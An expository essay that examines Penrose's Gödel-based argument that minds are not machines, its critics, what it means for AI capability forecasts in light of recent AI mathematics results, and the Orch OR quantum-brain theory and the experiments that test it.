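Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds are not machines. John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, later recalled writing the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article (Lucas, 2003). He argues that any machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, and that if the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula it cannot produce as true. He adds that people can see that this formula is true, and concludes that no machine can be an adequate model of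 the mind.

The third premise is the weak one, because people can see that a system's Gödel sentence is true only if they can see that the system is consistent, and for a large program they usually cannot. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that if human reasoning were a sound formal system F, people would be able to prove the conditional "if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", but not that F is consistent. That seems to be roughly their situation with any program as complicated as a brain.

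Penrose's version in *Shadows* is more careful:

1. If mathematicians' ways of establishing P-sentences are computable, some algorithm A captures them.
2. Those ways are sound, apart from slips that mathematicians can correct.
3. If mathematicians could know that A is sound, they would also know that C_k(k) never halts. A cannot establish that, so A would not capture their ways of establishing P-sentences after all.

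Penrose concludes that mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Few of his critics dispute this. But mathematicians could still be using an unsound algorithm, or one whose soundness nobody can recognise, and Penrose needed to rule out both.

Mathematicians accept a proof because they understand its steps, so Penrose found it hard to believe that they are following an algorithm that nobody could understand. He also doubted that evolution could have produced such an algorithm. It would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, an ability that was of no use to early humans. Natural selection could more easily have favoured a general capacity to understand, which in his view is not an algorithm.

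*Shadows* also contains a newer argument, which avoids the need to inspect any algorithm. Penrose (1996), replying to nine *Psyche* reviewers, complained that only Chalmers had discussed it. Imagine a mathematician who considers the possibility that a system F captures every method of proof open to humans:

1. She supposes that she "is" F, in this sense.
2. She trusts her own methods of proof, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which consists of F plus the statement that she is F.
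3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But she has just derived it from the supposition that she is F, which is the kind of reasoning F′ was meant to include.
6. She is therefore not F, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

### Four positions, and the one that limits machines

Penrose believed that if human understanding is not computable, the physical processes behind it cannot be computable either. He therefore looked for new physics in the brain, and he and Stuart Hameroff developed a theory called Orch OR. He distinguished four positions on computation and awareness to show where his view stood among its rivals.

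| Position | What it holds | Can a computer match a person's outward behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation produces awareness | Yes |
| B | A computer can simulate the brain's physical action, but the simulation produces no awareness | Yes |
| C | The brain's physical action produces awareness, and no computer can properly simulate that action | No, according to Penrose |
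| D | No scientific account, physical or computational, can explain awareness | Left open |

Penrose holds C. Someone who holds B can accept every forecast in this field and still believe that the machines will feel nothing. Chalmers points out that D, which is about explanation, is compatible with any of the other positions, and he combines it with A himself. He recommends asking separately what it takes to simulate a person's physical action, to produce awareness, and to explain awareness. Only the first question bears on what machines will be able to do.

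Even C, as worded in the table, does not quite limit capability. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, another of the *Psyche* reviews, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) argues that a computer may be able to match the outputs of a process that no computer can simulate. He imagines a brain that checks, one by one, whether every whole number is the sum of four squares. No computer can get through infinitely many numbers, but one can still give the same answer, "yes", by proving the theorem. To limit capability, Penrose needs the stronger claim that no computer can reliably produce the behaviour. He makes that claim in *Shadows*, where he predicts that a robot's lack of consciousness would show after a sufficiently long interrogation.

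He makes that prediction because he thinks real intelligence requires understanding, and understanding requires awareness. On this view, a machine without awareness must sooner or later fail at something that takes intelligence. A review in the mathematics magazine Plus observes that the book treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms. This makes the link between intelligence and awareness easy to miss and hard to test. McDermott questions the link by pointing to five-year-old children, who are aware but don't understand Gödel's theorem. He thinks the dependence runs the other way, and that a system would have to be intelligent before anyone could recognise it as conscious.

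Penrose drew some evidence from a set of chess problems composed by William Hartston and David Norwood. Some were meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. The results separated people from computers almost completely. Penrose argued that this was because computers search while people understand. If a player has p possible moves at each turn, looking n turns ahead means examining about pⁿ positions, and human judgement discards most of them. McDermott accepted the formula but thought it had nothing to do with awareness, since AI programmers routinely write rules of thumb that discard unpromising moves. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, three years after *Shadows*, showed that a machine without human understanding could win at an activity Penrose had used to illustrate the importance of that understanding, though it did not show that computers had mastered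 those particular problems.

Penrose's link between understanding and awareness gives forecasters no independent reason to expect a limit on machines. His case for a limit depends on whether Gödel's theorem shows that people can produce answers that no computation can. If it did, machines would face a limit whether or not awareness explained it.

### Can a reasoner know that it is sound?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that a program simulating a mathematician's brain might be as long as a telephone book, and that people could write it down and still be unable to tell whether it produces only correct proofs. Chalmers similarly argues that a neural network does not divide into axioms and rules of inference that a mathematician could check one by one, as Penrose assumes a program does. Logicians can construct an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated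 as the network, and a mathematician could not tell by inspecting them whether they are valid.

Maudlin applies this to Penrose himself. A simulation of Penrose's brain would describe every particle in it and the laws by which they move, and Penrose could not read it in a lifetime. He might still believe it was sound because he trusted his own reasoning and had been told that the copy was accurate. Gödel's theorem allows this conclusion because it would rest on evidence about the physical world, and the theorem rules out only a proof of F's consistency within F.

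Penrose had an answer that addressed trained systems, which AI developers now build instead of writing programs line by line. He granted that the finished program might be too complicated to understand. But he argued that AI researchers would know the procedures that produced it, such as training an artificial neural network or imitating natural selection, because they would have designed them. One could then use these procedures to construct the formal system that corresponds to the machine's mathematical beliefs, and apply Gödel's theorem to it.

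Penrose's argument requires knowing that a program is sound, meaning that it asserts only truths. Developers today know their training procedures in detail, but this does not establish that the resulting model is sound, and it plainly is not. Penrose tried to establish soundness with a further argument about removing errors, discussed below.

The newer argument does not require inspecting F, so these objections do not apply to it. Chalmers found it much more challenging and identified the problem in its second step, where the mathematician trusts her own methods. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that a reasoner who is certain of being consistent runs into a contradiction, even without assuming that the reasoner is a computer. Let H be the sentence "this reasoner does not believe H". If the reasoner believed H, it could notice that it did, and it would contradict itself. It can therefore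 work out that if it is consistent, it does not believe H, which would make H true. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it comes to believe H and so contradicts itself.

The derivation does not mention computation, so Chalmers concludes that Penrose has blamed the wrong assumption. The contradiction arises without assuming "she is F", so it is no reason to reject that assumption. People may well be sound, but they cannot know this with the absolute certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

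Penrose replied that the contradiction comes from allowing the reasoner to make claims of any kind. H is a claim about belief, whereas his own argument deals only with P-sentences. He imagined a being that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. This being could also think privately that all its assertions are true without contradiction, so trust in one's own soundness can be harmless if it is suitably restricted.

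Logicians have since examined whether the newer argument still works under such a restriction. This is difficult because "she is F" is a claim about what people can prove, and the argument has to treat it as something that can be true and can be used in proofs. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to need a notion of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth. That makes his premises inconsistent, and the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or require further assumptions. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. It constructs one theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that the paper calls pathological.

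Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, calls this the most sophisticated argument that the mind cannot be mechanised. He concludes that it requires unrestricted notions of truth and of provability, and he constructs a system, DTK, that has both. In DTK he can prove a weaker conclusion, which Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. Gödel held that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve, but he did not claim to have shown which.

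Feferman thought Gödel was right to be cautious. He found a string of technical errors in *Shadows*, most of them about the exact condition that Gödel's theorem places on a system, but judged that correcting them would not change Penrose's case. Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman was an unusual critic because he was already convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible. He wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

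In the companion paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Koellner defines "mechanised" to mean that an idealised human mind and some idealised machine would produce the same mathematics. Both have unlimited time and memory and make no mistakes. A proof that the two differ would not by itself show that an actual mathematician, with only a few decades to work, can do anything that an actual computer cannot.

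### What follows if mathematicians make mistakes

McDermott's main objection is that mathematicians are not sound, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood exposed a flaw in 1890. McDermott saw no reason to think that any other period has been free of such errors. If the algorithm that captures human mathematics sometimes errs, nobody can infer that its Gödel sentence is true, because the inference depends on soundness.

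Penrose replied that mathematicians could correct Kempe's mistake, and did. His argument concerns what people can establish in principle, judged by an ideal standard of proof that they can recognise, given enough time. He added that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the sciences that depend on it would collapse.

That last step is not justified. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one inconsistency makes a formal system useless. But a computer can follow exact rules and still reach contradictory conclusions on one topic and reliable ones on another. McDermott describes a program that prints "P and not-P" for almost any sentence P but answers correctly when someone enters "The earth is flat". A program could do mathematics as well as people do, and make as many mistakes, even if no consistent formal system has the program's conclusions as its theorems.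 Science could continue despite those mistakes, as it has despite the mistakes of mathematicians.

Not every critic wants to rely on the objection that human reasoning may be unsound. Chalmers prefers to grant that people have a sound underlying ability. Otherwise, he says, it would seem that people can do some arithmetic only because they are unsound, which he finds hard to believe. Computationalists therefore disagree about where Penrose's argument fails, but he has to answer all of their objections for it to succeed.

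Penrose tried to close this loophole by filtering out the errors. He proposed taking every possible version of a mathematical robot in every possible environment and keeping only the conclusions on which most of them agree, so that random errors would cancel out and the remaining conclusions would be sound. McDermott replied that mathematicians need teachers, colleagues and reasons to care about a problem, so the simulation would have to contain worlds full of people. It would be hard even to find the mathematicians in it, let alone to know that the majority's conclusions are never wrong.

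McDermott extracted a valid theorem from this part of the book. Suppose that a community of mathematicians gets 500 years to answer a question and another 500 to look for mistakes, and that no error ever survives. If a program were reliable in this way, with a time limit set by the length of the question, there would be true statements that it could not establish. Penrose also needed to show that people could establish those statements, and McDermott could not find that step. McDermott imagines a program that is as good a mathematician as Carl Friedrich Gauss. The construction would not yield a theorem that people find easy and the program cannot prove, because the program, like Gauss, is not perfectly reliable.

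The Gödelian arguments therefore do not show that people can do mathematics that no machine can. Their failure leaves open whether machines can do all the mathematics that people can, and Penrose might still be right about the brain for reasons unrelated to Gödel.

### What the argument could imply for a forecast

If Penrose is right, no amount of computing power, whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or any other figure, would be enough for a computer to match the whole range of human abilities. Forecasts such as Moravec's would be wrong to assume that adequate hardware leads to matching performance. Forecasters would still need to know which tasks machines would fail at, and Gödel's theorem is little help with that.

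Maudlin points out that Penrose cannot understand a question that takes 100,000 years to pronounce, so the number of conversations he could have is finite. Some program therefore contains a suitable reply for each point in each conversation, and it would answer exactly as Penrose does without understanding anything. McDermott notes that the same is true of mathematics, because for any given length there is a program that consists of a table of all the true statements of that length. Every exam, benchmark or job consists of finitely many tasks of limited length, so some program gets them all right even if human understanding is not computable.

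Penrose answered "be reasonable!", and he had two good points. First, no computer could hold a table that large. If questions are 100 characters long and use 30 different characters, there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, possible strings. Second, somebody has to fill in the table. A programmer who lists the correct answers to a set of P-sentences must already have a way to find them, and Penrose claims that finding them takes understanding.

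These replies shift the question from which programs exist to which programs people can find and run. The second question is the right one for a forecast, but Gödel's theorem has no direct bearing on it. If there is a practical limit, machines might do well on questions resembling those already solved but fail where a new idea is needed, and more computing power or training would help little. The claim that such a limit exists is about efficiency, and it needs evidence from actual machines.

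Logicians have shown, as Feferman notes in his review, that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak formal systems, and apparently all the mathematics used in science does too. A computer could in principle prove any theorem in these systems by listing every possible proof in order. Human mathematicians do not need to go beyond all formal systems for their usual work, so Penrose's alleged advantage lies outside nearly everything people would want an AI system to do.

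Feferman also observed that nobody does mathematics by listing proofs. Mathematicians find them through "a marvelous combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration", and he held that machines cannot share this understanding. Exhaustive search is too slow for hard problems, so machines with no substitute for insight would make no progress on them. This is a practical, testable version of Penrose's claim.

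In *Shadows*, Penrose imagines a robot mathematician discussing logic with its designer. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Language models now discuss Gödel's theorem fluently, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment interrogators took one of them for a person more often than not. Those conversations lasted five minutes, which is not the "sufficiently long" interrogation Penrose had in mind, but he never specified a length. Because his prediction has no time limit, it cannot fail, and forecasters cannot use it to judge what machines will be unable to do by a given year.

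### The record in mathematics

Mathematics is the fairest test of the practical claim, since Penrose chose it. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

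The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the others.

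Penrose's point about the table can still apply to a test with known answers, because people who understood the problems wrote and solved them. It applies less easily to new theorems. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to a report in The Next Web that month, they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

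Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For these, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and valuable. The others have no such check, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, so not every manuscript can be counted as an established theorem yet. The manuscripts were released only a few days ago, and refereeing them will take far longer than that.

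None of this refutes the claim that human understanding is non-computable. The tests are finite, and a Lean proof is a proof within a formal system, so it cannot show whether machines can reach every mathematical truth that people can. Penrose could also say that the models, which learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, are drawing on the understanding of the people who wrote it. But forecasters mostly want to know what machines will be able to do, and if training can transfer enough human understanding to solve problems that no human had solved, a machine's lack of its own understanding does not limit it much.

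Penrose's answer to Maudlin also counts against his own argument. He pointed out that astronomers infer physical laws from a finite number of observations of the planets, and said that people's finite behaviour can likewise be evidence about the physics of the brain. But then the finite behaviour of machines is evidence too. If computation could not produce understanding, and difficult mathematics required it, machines' scores on new and difficult problems should have levelled off well below those of good mathematicians. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, their scores rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months.

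The record is weaker evidence about the parts of mathematics that no benchmark covers, such as deciding which questions are worth asking or which new axioms to accept. Penrose would expect machines to keep failing there. But machines can handle the step he made famous, from a system to its Gödel sentence. A machine can prove that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and mathematicians, too, often have to take the system's consistency on trust.

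## From 1994: quantum processes in neurons and the attempts to test them

Penrose turned to quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms, to find a process in the brain that no computer can reproduce. He thought the theory was incomplete. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, had already proposed that microtubules process information, and the two combined their ideas in Orch OR, short for orchestrated objective reduction. Experimenters can test parts of Orch OR without settling the dispute over Gödel.

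### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several alternatives such as two positions at once. Its later behaviour depends on all of them. The Schrödinger equation determines how the superposition changes over time, smoothly and without chance. Yet a physicist who measures the particle's position always finds it in one place. Textbooks account for this with a second rule, which says that when a measurement is made, the superposition jumps at random to one of its alternatives. This jump is called collapse, or reduction. The two rules conflict because a measuring device is made of particles that should obey the first one. Physicists have argued for about a century over how to resolve the conflict.

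Decoherence is the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings. Suppose a grain of dust in water is in a superposition of two positions a centimetre apart. A water molecule that bounces off the grain will travel in a direction that depends on where the grain is, so the molecule carries away a record of the position. After just one such collision, the two alternatives can no longer affect each other in any way an experimenter could detect, and the grain behaves as if it were in one place or the other. Builders of quantum computers, which calculate with superpositions, therefore isolate their machines and usually cool them close to absolute zero, whereas the brain is wet and its temperature is 37°C.

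### How Orch OR is supposed to work

Microtubules help cells to keep their shape and serve as tracks along which proteins haul supplies. They are hollow cylinders 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, assembled from a protein called tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, suppose that each tubulin has two states, which differ in the direction of a small electric or magnetic dipole, and that it can be in a superposition of both. They describe a cycle of four steps:

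1. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses set the states of the tubulins in its dendrites and cell body.
2. Tubulins in many neurons enter a shared superposition, which evolves by the Schrödinger equation and performs a quantum computation.
3. When the superposition becomes large enough, gravity makes it collapse to a single pattern, and a moment of consciousness occurs.
4. The resulting pattern influences whether the neurons fire, and so affects behaviour.

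The fourth step makes the theory relevant to forecasts, since a process can affect what a person does only if it alters spikes. Hameroff and Penrose support this step with recordings from awake animals, in which the voltage that triggers a spike varied more from one spike to the next than the standard model of the neuron predicts. They suggest that microtubules cause the extra variation. Ordinary noise in the membrane's channels could also cause it, so the recordings give little support to the quantum explanation in particular.

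The third step depends on a proposal that Penrose and the physicist Lajos Diósi reached separately. Mass curves space and time, so an object in two positions at once implies two slightly different curvatures at once. Penrose thinks such a combination is unstable and collapses by itself after an average time of

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is a physical constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For an object in two places, this is roughly the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. A superposition of a larger mass collapses faster. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that a lone electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years, and a ten-kilogram cat for less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

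To apply the formula to the brain, they took the rhythm of about 40 cycles per second that often accompanies conscious activity, which allows 25 milliseconds for each collapse:

E_G ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³³ joules

This energy is about a trillion times less than the thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G sets only the timing of the collapse and need not be as large as the energies of ordinary chemistry. Moving one carbon nucleus by its own width contributes about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so hundreds of trillions of nuclei must take part. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that this requires roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A neuron contains about 10⁹, and if one in a thousand takes part, the collapse involves 20,000 neurons. Other neuroscientists had proposed groups of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons as the basis of a conscious thought, so the number is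 not absurd. But Hameroff and Penrose chose the one-in-a-thousand fraction themselves and call all their numerical assignments extremely rough.

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a version that needs a much briefer superposition. Two vibrations at slightly different frequencies produce a slow pulsation, or beat, at the difference between them. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second, while each collapse could take only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. A faster collapse needs more mass, and they estimate that this one would involve about 10⁹ neurons, or 1% of the brain.

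The formula is computable. It gives the average time before collapse, and in the current form of the proposal the actual moment of each collapse is random, as in radioactive decay. Hameroff and Penrose separately conjecture that, in a well-isolated system, some unknown law determines the outcome in a way that no algorithm could. An experiment could therefore confirm that gravity causes collapse without giving any reason to think that brains do something computers cannot.

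### Tegmark's calculation and the reply

Orch OR requires the superposition to survive until gravity ends it. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), which a physics journal published in 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long such a superposition would last, starting with whole neurons. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and resting would have all those ions on both sides at once, and collisions with other ions and with water molecules would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

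For microtubules he considered the electrical pull of the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid. The ion's motion depends on where the microtubule's charge is, so it records the position much as the water molecule does for the grain of dust. The superposition lasts for about

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

where *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* its mass, *T* the temperature, *N* the number of electron charges in the superposition, *q* the charge of one electron, and *s* the distance between the two positions. The letters *k* and *g* are physical constants. More charge or a wider separation shortens the time. Tegmark got 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a signal takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule and thoughts take hundredths of a second or longer.

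In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński objected that Tegmark had analysed a theory nobody held. They recalculated the decoherence time with assumptions closer to Orch OR.

| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A kink in electric polarisation that travels along the tube | The state of a tubulin protein |
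| Distance between the two positions | About 24 nanometres, the width of the tube | About the width of an atomic nucleus, ten million times less |
| Electric charge | Net charge of about 940 electrons | A dipole, whose positive and negative charges partly cancel |
| Weakening of electric forces by the surrounding medium | None | Tenfold |
| Time to decoherence | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

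The separation accounts for most of the disagreement. The correction is fair, because Orch OR requires nuclei to shift only by about their own width. Hagan and colleagues still needed to raise their estimate from 10⁻⁴ seconds to 25 milliseconds, so they proposed that a gel of the protein actin forms around bundles of microtubules during each computation and keeps stray ions hundreds of nanometres away. This raises their estimate to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. Actin gels form in neurons, but nobody has shown that they shield a quantum state. The reply also compares the microtubule to a laser, which maintains an ordered quantum state at room temperature because a power source pumps energy into it faster than the surroundings disturb it.

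The recalculation has a weakness that matters more than the gel. It uses the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas a collapse within 25 milliseconds needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one shared superposition. Any ion that becomes correlated with the state of one tubulin destroys the superposition of all of them. If ions disturb the tubulins independently, the group loses its superposition about 2 × 10¹⁰ times sooner than a single tubulin, which would shorten the time from 10⁻⁴ seconds to around 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. So many tubulins are needed because each nucleus moves only a tiny distance, which protects each tubulin from decoherence but also involves very little gravitational energy.

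Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, whereas in laboratories they last longer at lower ones. They are right that the formula cannot hold at every temperature, but their own version contains the same factor of √T, so the objection applies equally to it.

Tegmark also gave an argument that does not depend on the details of microtubules. If patterns of firing play any part in conscious perception, then any quantum process involved must eventually affect neurons. Neurons decohere almost immediately, so whatever communicates with them will decohere too. Hameroff and Penrose's Orch OR model addresses this by alternating the quantum phase with a classical phase, in which microtubules exchange signals with the rest of the cell. This requires the microtubules' isolation to switch on and off about 40 times a second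 across thousands of neurons.

The physicists Rosa and Faber concluded in *Quantum Models of Mind* that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they disputed some of the reply to Tegmark and thought that he had not ruled out every quantum theory of the brain. Henry Stapp, another physicist, responded to Tegmark with a paper that borrowed his title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Stapp's own theory relies on decoherence, so rapid decoherence is not evidence against it. Tegmark's calculation is therefore strong evidence against large, lasting superpositions of charged matter in the brain, but much weaker evidence against other quantum effects.

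### Objections from neuroscience

Some critics argued that the brain would have little use for a quantum computer even if it could keep one running. In *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006) compare explaining the brain through quantum computation to explaining how birds fly by describing the chemical bonds in their feathers. The feathers depend on those bonds, but their stiffness and shape explain the flight. Transistors also depend on quantum mechanics, yet engineers design them so that individual quantum events do not change the result of a calculation. Litt and colleagues think neurons are similar. Knowing when a spike occurs to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information it carries, so events much briefer than that would average out as noise.

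They also doubted that evolution would have produced the necessary error correction. An ordinary computer protects a bit by storing several copies and taking the majority value. A quantum computer cannot do this, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and checking a state for errors can collapse it. Physicists have found other ways to correct errors, but these involve elaborate groups of linked particles. Hagan and colleagues had suggested that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might correct errors, but had not shown how.

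Microtubules are also found throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and Litt and colleagues asked whether carrots and rutabagas would then be conscious too. Hameroff and Penrose point to differences between neurons and other cells. Microtubules in dendrites are short, point in both directions and have caps that stop them from falling apart, so they could in principle hold information for a long time. These differences answer the question about carrots, but stability over months is not evidence of superposition.

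Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, objected that the brain's two main ways of signalling, the spike and the release of transmitter, both involve thousands of ions or molecules and would destroy any superposition. Neurons could therefore exchange only classical information, the kind an ordinary computer can store. Hameroff responded to Litt and colleagues in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, arguing that Orch OR is compatible with ordinary neural computation and that such computation may be unable to explain the 40-cycle rhythm. Since the two can coexist, showing that neurons compute in the ordinary way does not refute Orch OR, though it leaves the theory with less to explain.

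### Fisher's nuclear spins

In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed looking for quantum processes in the nuclei of the brain's phosphorus atoms. Many atomic nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets. The spin of a phosphorus nucleus responds to magnetic fields but hardly at all to the electric fields of passing ions, which destroy the superposition in Tegmark's calculation. Fisher argued that phosphorus is the only common element in the body whose nuclear spins could store quantum information for long. Quanta Magazine's *A New Spin on the Quantum Brain* (2016) describes a theory in which fragile quantum states might last for hours or even days.

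In Fisher's scheme, an enzyme splits a molecule that contains two phosphate groups, and the spins of the two phosphorus nuclei remain entangled, so neither has a definite state apart from the other. Clusters of calcium and phosphate called Posner molecules then form around the phosphates and protect them. Some of the clusters enter different neurons. Two clusters may stick together, depending on their spins, and those that do then break up and release calcium. Because calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitter, entangled clusters could make distant neurons fire together.

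Fisher's scheme connects a quantum state to a known step in signalling more clearly than Orch OR does. Each link still needs evidence, and nobody has shown that Posner molecules exist in living neurons. Agarwal and colleagues calculated in 2023 that entanglement in these molecules would last less than a second, although smaller calcium phosphate clusters might preserve it for hundreds of seconds. Fisher's process would be a form of quantum computation and involve no non-computable physics, so it would not support Penrose's claim about machines.

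### What the experiments tested

An experiment that supported the whole of Orch OR would have to find a quantum state in working neurons, show that the state changes their firing, and connect it with consciousness. Experimenters have so far worked on these steps separately.

The most direct test of gravity-related collapse would be to put a small object into superposition and see how long it lasts. Hameroff and Penrose suggest using a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre across, held in two positions a nucleus-width apart for seconds or minutes. This was just beyond existing technology when they wrote. Donadi and colleagues (2021) tried an indirect method in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*. In Diósi's version of the theory, collapse gives particles small random kicks, and charged particles emit radiation when kicked. Donadi's team placed a germanium detector in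 the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays, and looked for radiation above the expected background. They found too little to support the simplest form of the theory.

Their result limits how narrowly the theory can spread the mass of each nucleus when calculating E_G. A narrower spread means more energy, faster collapse and more radiation. The simplest version implies a spread of about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in the detector's crystal, but the measurements require at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. This seriously undermines the calculation for 25 milliseconds, in which Hameroff and Penrose treated each nucleus as a ball only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres in radius. If the mass is spread 20,000 times more widely, shifting it by the width of a nucleus hardly changes its distribution, and the energy falls by a factor of roughly 10¹³. The collapse would then need about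 10²³ tubulins, but 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁹ tubulins each have only 10²⁰.

Derakhshani and colleagues (2022) worked out the consequences in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory* and judged Orch OR highly implausible if it depends on the simplest version of gravity-related collapse. Penrose's own proposal does not specify random kicks and so does not predict the radiation, so the Gran Sasso experiment has not excluded it. That experiment tests a quantum effect in a crystal and involves neither neurons nor consciousness.

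Most of the evidence that Orch OR's supporters cite for quantum effects in living things concerns smaller systems. Hameroff and Penrose point to photosynthesis, in which plants seemed to use superpositions to carry energy through proteins at ordinary temperatures. But Cao and colleagues reviewed later measurements in *Quantum biology revisited* (2020) and concluded that those superpositions are too brief to matter to the process. Hameroff and Penrose also cite Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan, which found that single microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at particular frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz. They regard this as clear evidence of quantum states at brain temperature, but classical objects also have resonant frequencies, so the finding does not establish superposition.

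Babcock and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence of a quantum effect in microtubules. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then emits light. When many tryptophans share the energy of one absorbed photon, they can emit it together, faster than any one would alone, an effect called superradiance. The group calculated that it could involve more than 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule. In purified protein at room temperature, the share of absorbed photons re-emitted as light rose from about 11% in loose tubulin to about 18% in assembled microtubules, as the theory predicted. The experiment involved no neurons, so it tested the quantum effect but not its role in signalling. The light emerges within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than a spike, and a shared photon falls far short of the vast superposition that Orch OR requires.

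Other experiments have studied consciousness. Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, whereas Litt and colleagues pointed to growing evidence that anaesthetics act on ion channels in the membrane. Khan and colleagues (2024), working in Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College, gave male rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then had them breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane. Treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright, and researchers use this loss as a sign of unconsciousness. The difference was large compared with the variation between animals.

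The result suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but the group did not measure any quantum state. Microtubules carry materials to synapses and support the cell's structure, so a drug that stabilises them could change a neuron's response to isoflurane through classical processes. In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that evidence of this kind, together with the evidence for quantum effects in microtubules, supports a quantum theory of consciousness. The two kinds of evidence have not yet been connected, because the rat experiment, which bears on consciousness, did not test for quantum effects, and the ultraviolet experiment, which did, was done outside the brain.

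The experiment that comes closest to joining them involves nuclear spin. Li and colleagues (2018) anaesthetised mice with four isotopes of xenon, which are chemically almost identical. Mice needed roughly 40 to 50% more of the two isotopes whose nuclei have spin than of the two without it to lose the righting reflex. Mass is an unlikely explanation, because xenon-131, which has spin, and xenon-132, which does not, differ in mass by less than 1%. If the result holds up, nuclear spin can influence a drug's effect on consciousness. That would not show that the brain uses nuclear spins when no xenon is present.

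Straub and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Fisher, tested an earlier step in his proposed mechanism. They added lithium-6 or lithium-7 to solutions in which calcium phosphate was forming, and under some conditions more particles formed with lithium-7. Fisher's theory predicts a difference because the two isotopes have different nuclear spins, though they also differ in mass by about 15%. The group calls the result evidence for a possible quantum effect. They worked in test tubes and did not test signalling or consciousness.

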